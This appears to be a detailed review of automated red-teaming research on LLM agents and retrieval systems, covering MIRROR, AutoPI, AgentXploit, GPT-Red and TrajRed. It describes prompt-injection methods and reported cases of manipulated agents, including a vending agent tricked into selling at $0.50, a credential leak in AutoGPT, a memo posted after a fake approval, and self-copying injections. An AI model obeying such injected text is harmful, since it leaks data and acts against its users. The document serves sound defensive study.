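| Text poisoning | 100 | 47% | GCG 79%, PAIR 77%, TAP 72%, open-loop prompting 63%, prior sampling 58% |
| Image poisoning | 25 | 76% | Text drawn on the image 52%, text hidden in the pixel data 32% |
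| Direct queries | 100 | 31% | Open-loop prompting 24%, prior sampling 20%, PAIR 3%, GCG 1%, TAP 0% |
| Tool choice | 100 | 97% | Toolflip 86% |

Open-loop prompting generates a new attack each time without using earlier results. Prior sampling draws attacks from MIRROR's memory and skips the check for copies. GCG normally uses a model's internal gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply. This test used a substitute for GCG that could only send queries, so the substitute's 79% and 1% are not results for the original method.

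The contrast between GCG's two scores shows how misleading a test on one surface can be. MIRROR's results vary less, which Singh and colleagues present as its main strength. But averaged over the two surfaces where both ran, MIRROR succeeded in 39% of cases, while open-loop prompting, a much simpler method, succeeded in 43.5%. MIRROR's lead on direct queries is seven cases in a hundred, which chance could easily produce, and its lead on images is six cases out of 25. The tool-choice result is firmer. MIRROR needed about one query to the real target per success, compared with about two for Toolflip.

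The success rates also measure different things. In the tool-choice test, the target model chose between document search and web search, and an attack succeeded if it made the model pick the wrong tool or fill in the wrong details. The software never carried out the call. A wrong search is much less serious than an email that sends out a personnel record, so the 97% success rate, though the highest, is not enough reason to fix tool choice first.

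In the text-poisoning test, the researchers added a fixed poisoned passage to the prompt and let the search reword the user's question. The outsider in path A writes the document but has no control over what an employee asks, so the 47% applies to a different attacker, a hostile user exploiting a document that is already poisoned. The test also skips retrieval, as NVIDIA's probes do.

### Counting only new attacks

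MIRROR has the lowest raw success rate of the six methods on text poisoning. When Singh and colleagues exclude successful attacks that exactly match one already in the benchmark, PAIR falls from 77% to 7%, TAP from 72% to 6% and prior sampling from 58% to 9%. The scores for GCG, open-loop prompting and MIRROR don't change, so MIRROR moves up to third, behind GCG and open-loop prompting, which use no stored attacks.

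PAIR, TAP and prior sampling lost so much because they started from a pool of known attacks, and 73% to 84% of their output was exact copies. If a stored attack works on the first try, PAIR doesn't need to rewrite it, so the drop may reflect the starting pool more than the method. In a different comparison, *OpenRT* (2026) gave PAIR a diversity score of 0.787, among the highest of the attacks it tested.

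Replaying old attacks is a sensible way to check that an earlier fix works, but it reveals little about how the system would fare once its owner has blocked the known texts. Singh and colleagues simulated this blocking by having the target refuse up to 10,000 known attacks. Of the attacks that PAIR and TAP then generated, 93% to 97% duplicated others from the same run.

Exact matching is a weak test of novelty because a copy with one word changed passes it. Some of MIRROR's own edits, such as replacing letters with digits or encoding the text, would hide a copy from both comparisons. The memory also comes from the same benchmark as the test cases, so a lightly altered stored answer could count as new. The 47% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often MIRROR found something new in this test. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases can pass, but they chose exact matching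 because a similarity score would need a cut-off, and the number of duplicates would depend on that choice.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses such a similarity score. For each harmful behaviour, it turns the attacks into vectors and averages the cosine distance between every pair. The score catches many paraphrases, but surface changes to a text can raise the distance without adding a new idea.

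Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, instead count the techniques used in successful attacks. They label each success using a published list of 34 ways to construct a prompt injection, such as posing as an authority or switching language. They ran their tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. With the same amount of computing, an attacker called CtH succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 43% for the version of AutoPI designed for variety. Yet AutoPI's successes covered 31 techniques and CtH's only 21, even though CtH had extra attempts for the technique count. More than 99% of CtH's successes relied on a claim of authority.

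AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it writes its attacks from the same list that the researchers use to score them. The researchers labelled every attack by its text alone, ignoring the attacker's intent, and also compared equal samples of 98 successful attacks. AutoPI's lead over CtH shrank to 22.9 techniques against 16.5, so the list and the sample sizes explain only part of the original gap. A defender who trained a model on CtH's attacks would mainly teach it to distrust claims of authority.

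### When the simulator differs from the target

A simulator saves queries only if it responds much like the target. Singh and colleagues warn that the success rate is often lower in the final replay than during the search, even when the simulator and the target are the same model, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Choosing the best of many simulated attempts would produce part of this gap on its own. Suppose 24 drafts each have a 10% chance of success on any run. The chance that at least one succeeds in simulation is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%, but a draft that succeeds there still has only a 10% chance when the agent sends it to the real system. A red-team report based on simulated successes would make this system look far more vulnerable to attack than it is.

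An attack developed on a simulator may not work on the running system if the two use different models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran TAP and the original, gradient-based GCG on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%. Attacks tuned on the small models did not transfer to GPT-5, but TAP succeeded about 5% of the time when it queried GPT-5 directly. A system that resists transferred attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks tuned on its own model.

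MIRROR's worst result, which probably has a related cause, was on CyberRAG, an assistant that reads security logs and emails, looks up reference material and returns a report in a strict format. The baselines beat MIRROR there. Singh and colleagues attribute this to MIRROR's memory, which was full of attacks on other kinds of system, and to its simulator, which imitated CyberRAG poorly. The test included only nine cases of text poisoning and 28 direct queries, too few to measure how large the disadvantage is. The result still matters because CyberRAG searched a real set of documents, while the general assistant received the poisoned passage without having to retrieve it.

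The experiments don't show which part of MIRROR is responsible for its successes or failures, because Singh and colleagues did not switch off the memory, the duplicate rule and the final check one at a time. Their budget of eight queries also counts only calls to the target, so MIRROR's 24 simulations are not counted when it is compared with methods that have no simulator. This is fair if the target limits or monitors queries, but not if the tester's main concern is total cost.

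### Searching for techniques and for outcomes

MIRROR takes the harmful goals, the attack surfaces and the list of edits as given, and searches for texts that work. If nobody has listed the right goal or kind of edit, more searching won't find it. Two systems from 2025 search for some of these inputs as well.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent to draw new attacks from the research literature. The agent searches for recent papers and scores them for novelty and reported success. It writes a proposal for each promising method, sometimes combining ideas from several papers, and turns the proposal into working code. It tests the code on a sample from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and revises any attack that succeeds less than 30% of the time. A second agent chooses among the finished attacks using a memory of how well each attack, and each combination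 of attacks, has worked.

The library started with four human-chosen attacks and gained eight more. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the original four had a success rate of 75%, the eight additions on their own 78%, and the full library 82%. (The paper's text gives 86% for the full library, but both of its tables give 82%.) On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer had a success rate of 28%, against 14% for the next best method, but on GPT-4o it reached 69% and AutoDAN-Turbo reached 76%.

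TAP made 632 to 762 model calls per test case in the same experiments. These include calls to the attacker's own models, so the count isn't directly comparable with MIRROR's budget, but it suggests that eight queries to the target gave TAP little room to search.

AutoRedTeamer starts from risk categories or harmful requests that it is given. Its targets were chat models from 2024 with no documents or tools. It can add new attack techniques soon after they are published. If used in this form on the staff assistant, it could look for new ways to extract a forbidden answer, but it would not discover that the assistant can email a personnel record.

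*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with a list of the agent's tools and some broad risk categories, such as leaking private information. For each category, the program generates six specific outcomes, then five tests for each outcome. Each new test must differ from the earlier ones in its sequence of tools or its hostile content. The program also varies whether the danger comes from the user or from something the agent reads.

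For the staff assistant, one outcome might be the disclosure of a salary record. The program could list path A, in which a supplier proposal causes the assistant to email the record, and path B, in which a user simply asks for it.

Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues used SIRAJ to generate 1,920 tests for 16 agents. Each set of 30 tests covered one agent and one risk category and contained an average of 28.4 different tool sequences. A version that wrote all 30 tests without first listing outcomes or seeing its earlier tests averaged 15.6. Listing the outcomes first raised this to 18.3, so most of the gain came from showing the model its earlier tests. Agent-SafetyBench, an existing fixed benchmark of 429 tests, averaged 5.8. A random sample of 429 SIRAJ tests averaged 6.6, so almost all of SIRAJ's lead over the benchmark came from running more tests.

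SIRAJ then rewrites the tests that the agent refuses, using a fixed list of persuasion strategies, for up to three rounds. Against agents running GPT-5 mini, three independent rewrites turned 34.2% of the refused tests into successful attacks. Giving the attacker its earlier attempts raised this to 37.8%, and adding the agent's tool calls and responses raised it to 45.6%. These records are therefore worth using when a tester can see them, even without access to the model itself. The study used simple simulated settings and did not cover groups of agents working together.

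*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a newer system from Google and Michigan State University, jointly varies the harmful consequence it aims for, the injection method and the place where the hostile text enters. Each successful combination counts as one vulnerability. In one case, the hostile text was the title of an empty chat channel, and the agent invited outsiders into the workspace. A tester who thought only about documents and emails would probably have missed this attack.

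Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, three published attack methods, including one based on tree search, succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests, though they had done well against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. ASPIRE reached 52.4% in AgentDojo's simulated settings, but it could choose its own harmful goals and write the user's request, while the published methods had to work with fixed tasks. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much better ASPIRE is at writing attacks. The older methods' low scores are still a reason to rerun an old red-team test with newer attackers before treating a model as safe.

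He and colleagues also ran each half of ASPIRE's search separately. The half that refines promising attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 different vulnerabilities. The half that looks for untested combinations had a lower success rate, 40.0%, but found 81. An owner deciding what to repair would learn more from the 81, although many of them may pass through the same tool and need only a single fix between them.

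## How do auditing agents trace a path from source code to a confirmed exploit?

Attacker agents such as MIRROR learn about a system by sending it inputs and reading the responses. A company that owns its assistant can also give an agent the source code. The code may show that a search function skips a permission check, which an outsider could only guess.

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this access. The Analyzer agent reads the project's repository (its code, settings and documentation) and writes down candidate attack paths. The Exploiter agent tries those paths on an isolated copy of the running system.

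The Exploiter can read the code too, but it has to attack through a channel that a real attacker could use, such as the chat window, an uploaded file or a web page that the system retrieves. It can't open protected files on the target, and an external verifier decides whether its attack succeeded.

### How the Analyzer builds a path record

A large repository contains far more code than a language model can usefully keep in its prompt, so the Analyzer stores its findings in a separate report and its unfinished work in an investigation queue.

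The Analyzer begins by mapping the folders and adding tasks to the queue, such as reading a tool's definition or finding every place where the program opens a file. It then carries out the highest-priority task and writes the result to the report. The result may be a code location, a data flow from one function to another, or a link that the Analyzer hasn't yet resolved. It can add or reorder tasks as it finds new evidence. It prioritizes evidence that connects an outside value to a sensitive operation, such as running a command, or that fills a gap in a candidate path. The search ends when the queue is empty or the budget runs out.

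At each step the model reads the stored report instead of the full search history, so a detail it found early is still available much later. When the evidence supports a complete path, the Analyzer writes a path record. The table lists the record's fields and gives an invented example for path B, in which an employee asks the staff assistant for a colleague's disciplinary file.

| Field | Example for path B |
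|---|---|
| Path type | Direct |
| Entry point | A question typed into the chat window |
| Sensitive operation | Reading a file from the document store |
| Supporting code locations | The line that sends the question to the search function, and the line where that function logs in with the assistant's own account |
| Preconditions | The index includes disciplinary files, and no later step checks who is asking |
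| Exploit hint (optional) | Ask for a file that the test user may not open |

An agent that reads the code has a good chance of finding path B if it connects the two code locations. Its record of the path remains a hypothesis until an attack based on it passes the verifier.

### Following a credential through AutoGPT

One case that Liang and colleagues examine comes from AutoGPT, an open-source agent that uses tools to carry out tasks. Version 0.4.2 has a function that downloads code repositories from a web address the model supplies. The function checks that this is a valid HTTPS address, but not that it belongs to GitHub. It then adds the owner's GitHub username and access key to the address so that the download can get past a login. If outside content leads the model to download from an attacker's server, the function sends the key to that server.

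Each part of this looks ordinary, because a download tool needs an address, a private repository needs a login, and the program has to connect to a server. The auditor can see the leak only by linking the source (an address that an attacker can influence), the transformation (adding the key) and the destination (the server at that address). A warning that the function puts credentials in web addresses would be correct, but a developer might respond by hiding the key from the logs, which would leave the leak open. The function needs to check the destination before it adds the key.

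Liang and colleagues compared their system with OpenAI's Codex, with both running on the same model. Codex opened the file containing this function, but the next file it opened was about image generation, and its final report never connected the address to the key. The example comes from cases that Codex missed, so it illustrates a difference between the systems but doesn't measure it.

*VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that models lose track of such links. It gave seven models 111 code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability, and asked them to cite the code that proved it. GPT-5.5 opened 73% of the relevant code but cited only 36%, and the other six models had larger gaps. On average, the models cited and correctly labelled 41% of the flawed code, 23% of the code that lets an attacker reach the flaw, and 17% of the code where the flaw becomes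 harmful.

Without the omitted code, whoever reads the report can miss the vulnerability. In a separate check, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 27% of trials when it saw only the code change, and in 75% when it also saw the relevant code from elsewhere in the repository.

A second AutoGPT case shows how the details of a path affect the repair. The program checks the first word of a command against its rules, then passes the whole line to the shell, the software that interprets commands. Codex reported one way to exploit this, and the Analyzer recorded two more. Blocking the characters that join two commands might stop the attack Codex found, but the other two would still work. Checking the same command that the program executes would fix the shared weakness and address all three.

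### Testing a candidate on an isolated copy

For a conventional software flaw, the Exploiter writes an input, sends it to the target, reads any error and tries again. For an attack that works through the model, the Exploiter adapts a template from a library of attacks to fit the target's normal work. If the attempt fails, the Exploiter's next prompt includes the failed text, the target's response and whatever part of the execution trace it is allowed to see in the test. When the target reads several outside records, the Exploiter can spread the attack across them. For example, an early record might set up a role or cue that a later one activates.

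In one test, the target has a flaw that lets an outsider read its files through a document-processing interface. The testers place a secret code in a file on the target, and the verifier checks whether the Exploiter returns the same code. Other verifiers check for a database change, an outgoing request or the effect of a command. An exploit counts as an end-to-end success only if it also matches a path that the Analyzer reported, so the system gets no credit for finding one flaw and exploiting an easier one.

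(The published example has a mismatch. The instructions name one file for the stolen code, while the verification criteria name another. If the actual test has the same error, it could reject a successful attack.)

Agreement among agents is a poor substitute for a practical test. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, wrongly agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single practical test refuted the finding.

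### Results on 72 real vulnerabilities

To test the whole process, Liang and colleagues assembled 72 vulnerabilities from 12 open-source agent projects, using public reports from 2023 to 2025. They kept a vulnerability only if it could cause concrete harm, the affected version still ran, and a program could check the outcome. They also confirmed each flaw in the code and ran a known exploit before including it.

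The benchmark has three modes. Analysis-only mode tests whether the Analyzer finds the known path, exploit-only mode supplies the vulnerability and tests the attack, and end-to-end mode requires both finding the path and a confirmed attack. The success rates below are averages over three runs.

| Test mode and system | Vulnerability supplied? | 59 direct paths | 13 indirect paths | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
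| Analysis-only, AgentXploit | No | 74.6% | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| Exploit-only, AgentXploit | Yes | 91.5% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| End-to-end, AgentXploit | No | 59.3% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| End-to-end, Codex | No | 40.7% | 28.2% | 38.4% |
| End-to-end, Codex with a matched token budget | No | 48.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |

AgentXploit leads the default version of Codex by about 31 percentage points on indirect paths and about 19 on direct paths. But there are only 13 indirect paths, so the 31-point lead amounts to four vulnerabilities. The evidence that AgentXploit does better overall is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has a special advantage with retrieved content.

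Part of AgentXploit's overall lead over Codex comes from persistence. In 92 of its 216 default runs, Codex reported that it was finished when it had no confirmed exploit, and in 88 of those it had tokens left. Liang and colleagues then told it to keep working and raised its token limit. Codex succeeded in 45.8% of runs with four times the default limit, and in 46.3% with the limit matched to AgentXploit's token use on each task.

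Codex and AgentXploit had the same token limit, but Codex averaged 76,000 tokens per run while AgentXploit averaged 108,000 and took about two and a half times as long. The more generous limit did not improve Codex's results further, so a larger budget alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems also differ in their instructions, tools and handling of context. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from path records.

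The benchmark is also uneven, with one project, GPT_Academic, supplying 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities. Both systems did better on that project than on the rest. In the first run, AgentXploit succeeded on 19 of those 22 vulnerabilities and 24 of the other 50, while Codex succeeded on 14 of the 22 and 14 of the 50. AgentXploit still leads when GPT_Academic is excluded, but its 48% success rate on the remaining vulnerabilities is a better guide than its overall 59% to how it might do on a different project. Even the 48% is weak evidence about RAG in particular, because LlamaIndex and RAGFlow, two projects built around retrieval, supply only five vulnerabilities in total.

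All the vulnerabilities were public, so the model may have learned about some of them in training. To test this, Liang and colleagues took 20 of the tasks, renamed functions and variables, deleted comments and moved the relevant files. The Analyzer's recovery rate fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%, so it evidently didn't depend much on familiar names, though it could still have recognised the underlying logic.

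Knowing some of the tasks in advance may have helped teams in a related competition. Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026) asked teams to build agents that exploit public vulnerabilities, and scored them on ten tasks released for practice and ten hidden ones. The published averages imply that four of the top five teams scored lower on the hidden tasks, including the winner, which scored 4.8 on the practice tasks and 3.9 on the hidden ones. The hidden tasks may have been harder, but an owner choosing an auditing agent should still test it on vulnerabilities its developers haven't seen.

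### Where the attempts failed

In AgentXploit's first run, 29 of the 72 attempts failed. In 20 of them, the Analyzer never reported the right path. In the other nine, it did, but the Exploiter could not produce a confirmed attack. The Analyzer had often located both the outside interface and the sensitive operation but had not established how they were connected, such as whether the program used the outside value and under what conditions.

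Finding the five indirect paths missed in the first end-to-end run might have added only one or two successes. That run succeeded on eight of the 13 indirect paths, and the Exploiter averaged only about nine even when the vulnerability was supplied. The breakdown assigns each failure to the first stage that went wrong, so it can't show whether a later stage would have failed on those five paths too.

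For direct paths, the hand-over from the Analyzer to the Exploiter may lose useful information. The Exploiter succeeded on 35 of the 44 direct paths it received from the Analyzer (80%), compared with 91.5% of the 59 in the exploit-only test, where it had the benchmark's own description. That description can be very detailed, and the published example includes the vulnerable function, the interface to use and the method of attack. The Analyzer's hint, by contrast, is optional. Fuller records might help, although the two success rates come from different sets of paths.

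### What false candidates cost

The recovery rate measures only whether the Analyzer found a known path, so an agent could score well while also reporting many false alarms. To check for this, Liang and colleagues reviewed all five candidates from one repository, the coding agent OpenHands. Two were valid and within the benchmark's scope, one was a real security problem outside it, and two were false. Precision is therefore 40% if only problems within scope count and 60% if any real security problem counts. Five candidates from one project are far too few to estimate precision on other projects.

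False reports have already overwhelmed some reviewers. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the software project curl permanently closed its reward programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because people could not keep up with the volume.

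It makes sense for an owner to review confirmed paths first and keep the others for later. Reviewing only the candidates that pass the verifier could save time, but in AgentXploit's first run it would have missed the nine real vulnerabilities that the Analyzer found and the Exploiter failed to confirm.

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited five open-source coding agents. It builds a graph of each agent's components, marks known or suspected weaknesses and existing defences on it, and follows the connections from outside inputs to sensitive operations. It then writes a conversation of up to five turns to test each path. It produced 70 candidate paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, a ratio of 63%. On a separate set of 20 known vulnerabilities in the agent OpenClaw, it found 15 with no false positives, while the same model working alone found two in each of two runs and none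 in a third.

Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with Agent Audit, which examines code without running it. On Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, AgentLens had 11 confirmed findings and Agent Audit had none. Agent Audit's false findings included dummy keys in test files, which it reported as exposed credentials.

If there isn't enough time to test every path, AgentLens ranks them with a simple formula:

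priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length.

Severity is the sum of the scores of all weaknesses on the path, and length is its number of components. The program divides each by the highest value among the candidate paths. A path with both the highest severity and the greatest length scores 0.4, while one with 80% of that severity and 40% of that length scores 0.44 and ranks higher. Because the weakness scores are added together, several minor weaknesses can outrank a single disastrous one. Lv and colleagues tested every path in their experiments, so they provide no evidence that testing paths in this order finds serious problems sooner.

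A confirmed attack may also be unlikely in practice. In one AgentLens test, a project's documentation contained an address inside a cloud provider's network, and the coding agent Aider requested it without checking the destination. But the test's instructions, written as if by the user, also told Aider to fetch that address, and Aider asks the user to confirm before fetching anything. To exploit the missing check, an attacker would therefore need considerable cooperation from the user. A path record should list what the user has to do as a precondition, so the risk score can account for it.

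Existing defences could also change the order in which vulnerabilities are repaired. Liang and colleagues compared seven of their successful attacks with ten standard firewall rules. Four of the attacks matched at least one rule, and the other three, including a prompt injection placed in a file, matched none.

### How good is the Exploiter on its own?

AgentDojo specifies where the attacker's text goes, so it tests the Exploiter without the Analyzer. Over 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, the Exploiter succeeded in 79.2% of cases, compared with 52.7% for AgentVigil and 41.5% for handwritten attacks. Its largest lead over AgentVigil was on travel tasks, where it succeeded in 75.4% of cases and AgentVigil in 23.3%. The agents under attack all ran GPT-4.1, and the Exploiter had up to 50 rounds per case.

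Much of this lead comes from the template library. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with a collection from earlier research, the Exploiter's success rate fell from 79.2% to 49.6%, slightly below AgentVigil's. Removing the target's responses and traces from the Exploiter's prompts reduced the rate to 69.1%. People curated the templates, so the system's success partly reflects their skill. An owner who adopts the system will need to keep the library up to date.

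AgentVigil's score also depends on the target. An earlier version of its paper, *AgentFuzzer* (2025), reported a score of 71% on AgentDojo against agents running o3-mini. Liang and colleagues' own comparison is the fairest because it tested both attackers against the same model.

### How much does privileged access matter?

AgentXploit and AgentLens both assume that the owner gives the auditor the full source code. Liang and colleagues state that this is not typical of an outside attacker. The difference matters less for the 12 projects in their benchmark, whose public code an attacker can also read, than for a company's private assistant. For a private assistant, a path that took hours of code analysis to find may be less urgent than one that a curious employee could discover by typing a question.

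*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated red-teaming services that attacked 10 real applications through their ordinary interfaces, without the source code. The services succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of their runs, and at least one run succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios. AgentXploit's rate was 59.3%, but its tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure the value of source code.

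One of their cases shows what each kind of access can reveal. An attacker posing as an ordinary member of a group chat asked its assistant for a confidential memo held by a private agent. The assistant refused at first. In the fourth round it accepted a manager's approval that the attacker had invented, and in the fifth it followed the attacker's instruction to ask the private agent, then posted the memo's secrets to the group. Someone who could read the application's settings would have known from the start that the two agents could exchange messages, but could not have learned from the code alone that the assistant would accept the invented approval.

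For the staff assistant, the auditor would also need the live settings. The code might correctly check every file's access label, but an administrator might have accidentally labelled the whole personnel folder as public. An audit that used only the repository and a test copy with clean sample data would miss this mistake, leaving path B open.

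## What happens when attacker and defender learn from each other?

A company that confirms an attack on its assistant will usually fix the flaw behind it. It can also train the model on the attack, show the attack to a monitor as an example of what to stop, or have an agent repair the system and then let the attacker try again. All of these methods improve the defence, and some also improve the attacker.

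### Training an attacker against changing defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker agent that OpenAI trained by self-play, in which the attacker and the models defending against it train at the same time. OpenAI trained both sides with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and adjusts it to make them more likely. It used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the same stage of training for its recent commercial models. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to help train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time.

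Each round begins with an ordinary task for an agent, such as searching files or answering email. The training program picks a defender, a harmful goal and one place where outside text enters, usually the result of a tool call. For path A through the staff assistant, the outside text would be the supplier proposal, and the goal would be to email out a personnel record. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original outside text. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises. The program discards these practice attempts, inserts the final version and has the defender continue from that point.

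GPT-Red earns a reward only if the final attack achieves the goal and changes only what a real attacker could change. The defender earns its reward by ignoring the injected instructions and finishing the user's task. A defender that stopped work whenever it suspected an attack would resist the attack but fail the task, so the reward encourages it to keep working.

When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, gave it an incentive to find each one's weakness. In a trial with nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one model often failed on others.

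Defenders also gained more from an attacker that was still learning. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with attacks from a fixed model that either could or could not practise on the defender. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defenders.

### How strong was GPT-Red?

*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, reports a test on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Some of this lead comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack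 that GPT-Red would miss.

In a more realistic test, the target was an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation. It then made the real agent cut an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included false information that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The simulator's close match to the target evidently helped, whereas MIRROR did poorly on CyberRAG, which its simulator matched badly.

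GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-Red could choose the order of the scenarios and apply what it learned in one to the next. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

### How much more robust was GPT-5.6?

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated, then tested it on several sets of attacks.

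| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% succeeded, compared with 94.8% against GPT-5.1 |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeeded, once a person had corrected a scoring error |
| Indirect attacks, datasets and coding tasks kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

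The last row is the most relevant to a RAG system, because retrieved documents carry indirect injections and the system will face attacks that its developers have not seen. It is also the least reassuring, although Wallace and colleagues made one of these sets especially hard by training on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and testing on the stronger half. Scoring errors also sometimes keep any model below 100%. Even so, the 0.05% failure rate for direct injections is a poor estimate of how often a poisoned document would succeed.

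The comparison between model versions doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, because the models also changed in other ways and OpenAI had already used earlier versions of the attacker in training. This began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and did not refuse more legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures for this.

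*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a later study by another team, shows how much such results depend on the attacker's budget. None of the models it tested was fully robust. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. Attacks were also stronger when the attacker could read the defender's reasoning. GPT-Red often had similar help in training, sometimes including the full record of the defender's run and the probabilities the defender gave to its words. Few outsiders would have this much information about a company's assistant.

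This kind of training does nothing to prevent path B, which needs only a missing permission check. It may also do little against path C, because a false leave policy contains no instructions for the model to resist.

### Injections that copy themselves

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a kind of attack it had found in June while training GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injections. Cross (2026) explains in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the hidden text gives the agent a harmful task and makes it copy the injection into its own output. In the simplest case, an assistant answering an email includes the whole original message in its reply, which carries the hidden text to the next reader. Other examples used files and Slack messages, and in one the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file.

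The examples show single agents copying an injection, not the injection spreading through a chain of agents. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a model trained in the style of GPT-Red found the email and file attacks on a small model based on GPT-5.4 mini, while an ordinary GPT-5.5 agent found the Slack attack on GPT-5.5. Finding the Slack attack therefore didn't require a specially trained attacker.

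OpenAI now includes self-copying among the goals it gives GPT-Red, so that future models will encounter such attacks in training. In a document store, self-copying can also make an attack harder to detect and remove. If the staff assistant can save files, it might copy hidden text from a supplier's proposal into a project report. The index could then list an employee as the author, and a filter that checks only outside documents would miss the copy. Deleting the original proposal would no longer remove the attack path.

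### Learning from attacks that nearly worked

GPT-Red's reward depends on whether the final attack succeeds, so a near miss earns no more than a complete failure. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, instead score how far the target got. Their attacker, TrajRed, starts with a reference path, which is a list of the tool calls that would carry out the harmful goal. The progress score is

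*R* = *M* / *K*,

where *K* is the number of calls on the reference path and *M* is the number the target made in the right order, counting from the first. Other calls may come in between. If the target skips a call, later ones don't count.

For path A, the reference path might have three calls: search the personnel folder, open a record, and email it to an outside address. The table shows three invented runs in which an employee asked about suppliers.

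| Tool calls after the supplier search | *M* | Score | Did the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the personnel folder | 1 | 0.33 | No |
| Search the personnel folder, open a record | 2 | 0.67 | No |
| Open a record directly, email it out | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A test based only on the outcome would treat the first two runs as the same. The progress score ranks the second attack above the first, so TrajRed can learn from the pair. The third run shows a weakness of the score, because the attack succeeded by a route that wasn't in the reference path.

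TrajRed rewrites six standard attack templates to suit the user's task. For each template and pair of user task and harmful goal in the training set, Zhu and Yang generated ten versions and ran them all. They then compared versions of the same attack and kept the pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.1, which gave them 16,143 pairs. The training minimises

loss = −Δ*R* · log σ( β [ log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)) ] ).

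Here *y*⁺ is the better version and *y*⁻ the worse one, π is the probability that the attacker in training gives to a version, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the attacker becomes more likely to write the better version and less likely to write the worse one. The factor Δ*R* is the difference between the two versions' scores, so pairs with a larger difference get more weight in the loss. Δ*R* is 0.33 for the first two runs in the table.

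Progress scores helped the attacker only when they were weighted. An attacker trained only on success and failure succeeded 37.0% of the time. With unweighted progress scores, the rate was lower, while the full method reached 41.8%. The best rival method, AdvAgent, reached 34.9%. The target in these tests was a small model, Qwen3-4B, working in AgentDojo's simulated settings.

These figures are averages that weight four settings equally, so the 14 travel tests count as much as the 82 workspace tests. If every test counts equally, TrajRed's lead over AdvAgent is smaller, at about 29% to 25%. In the workspace setting, which is closest to the staff assistant, the rates were 16.9% and 15.0%.

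The score can also count normal work as progress towards harm. In one of Zhu and Yang's examples, the attacker wants the agent to post the messages from every Slack channel to a website. A fixed template scored 0.833 because the agent made five of the six reference calls, listing the channels and reading four of them, though it never posted anything. But the user had asked it to find the channel with the fewest messages, which also involves listing and reading channels, so an agent that ignored the attack could have earned the same score. A tester could check for this by scoring the same task without an attack and comparing the results.

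### Turning old attacks into runtime checks

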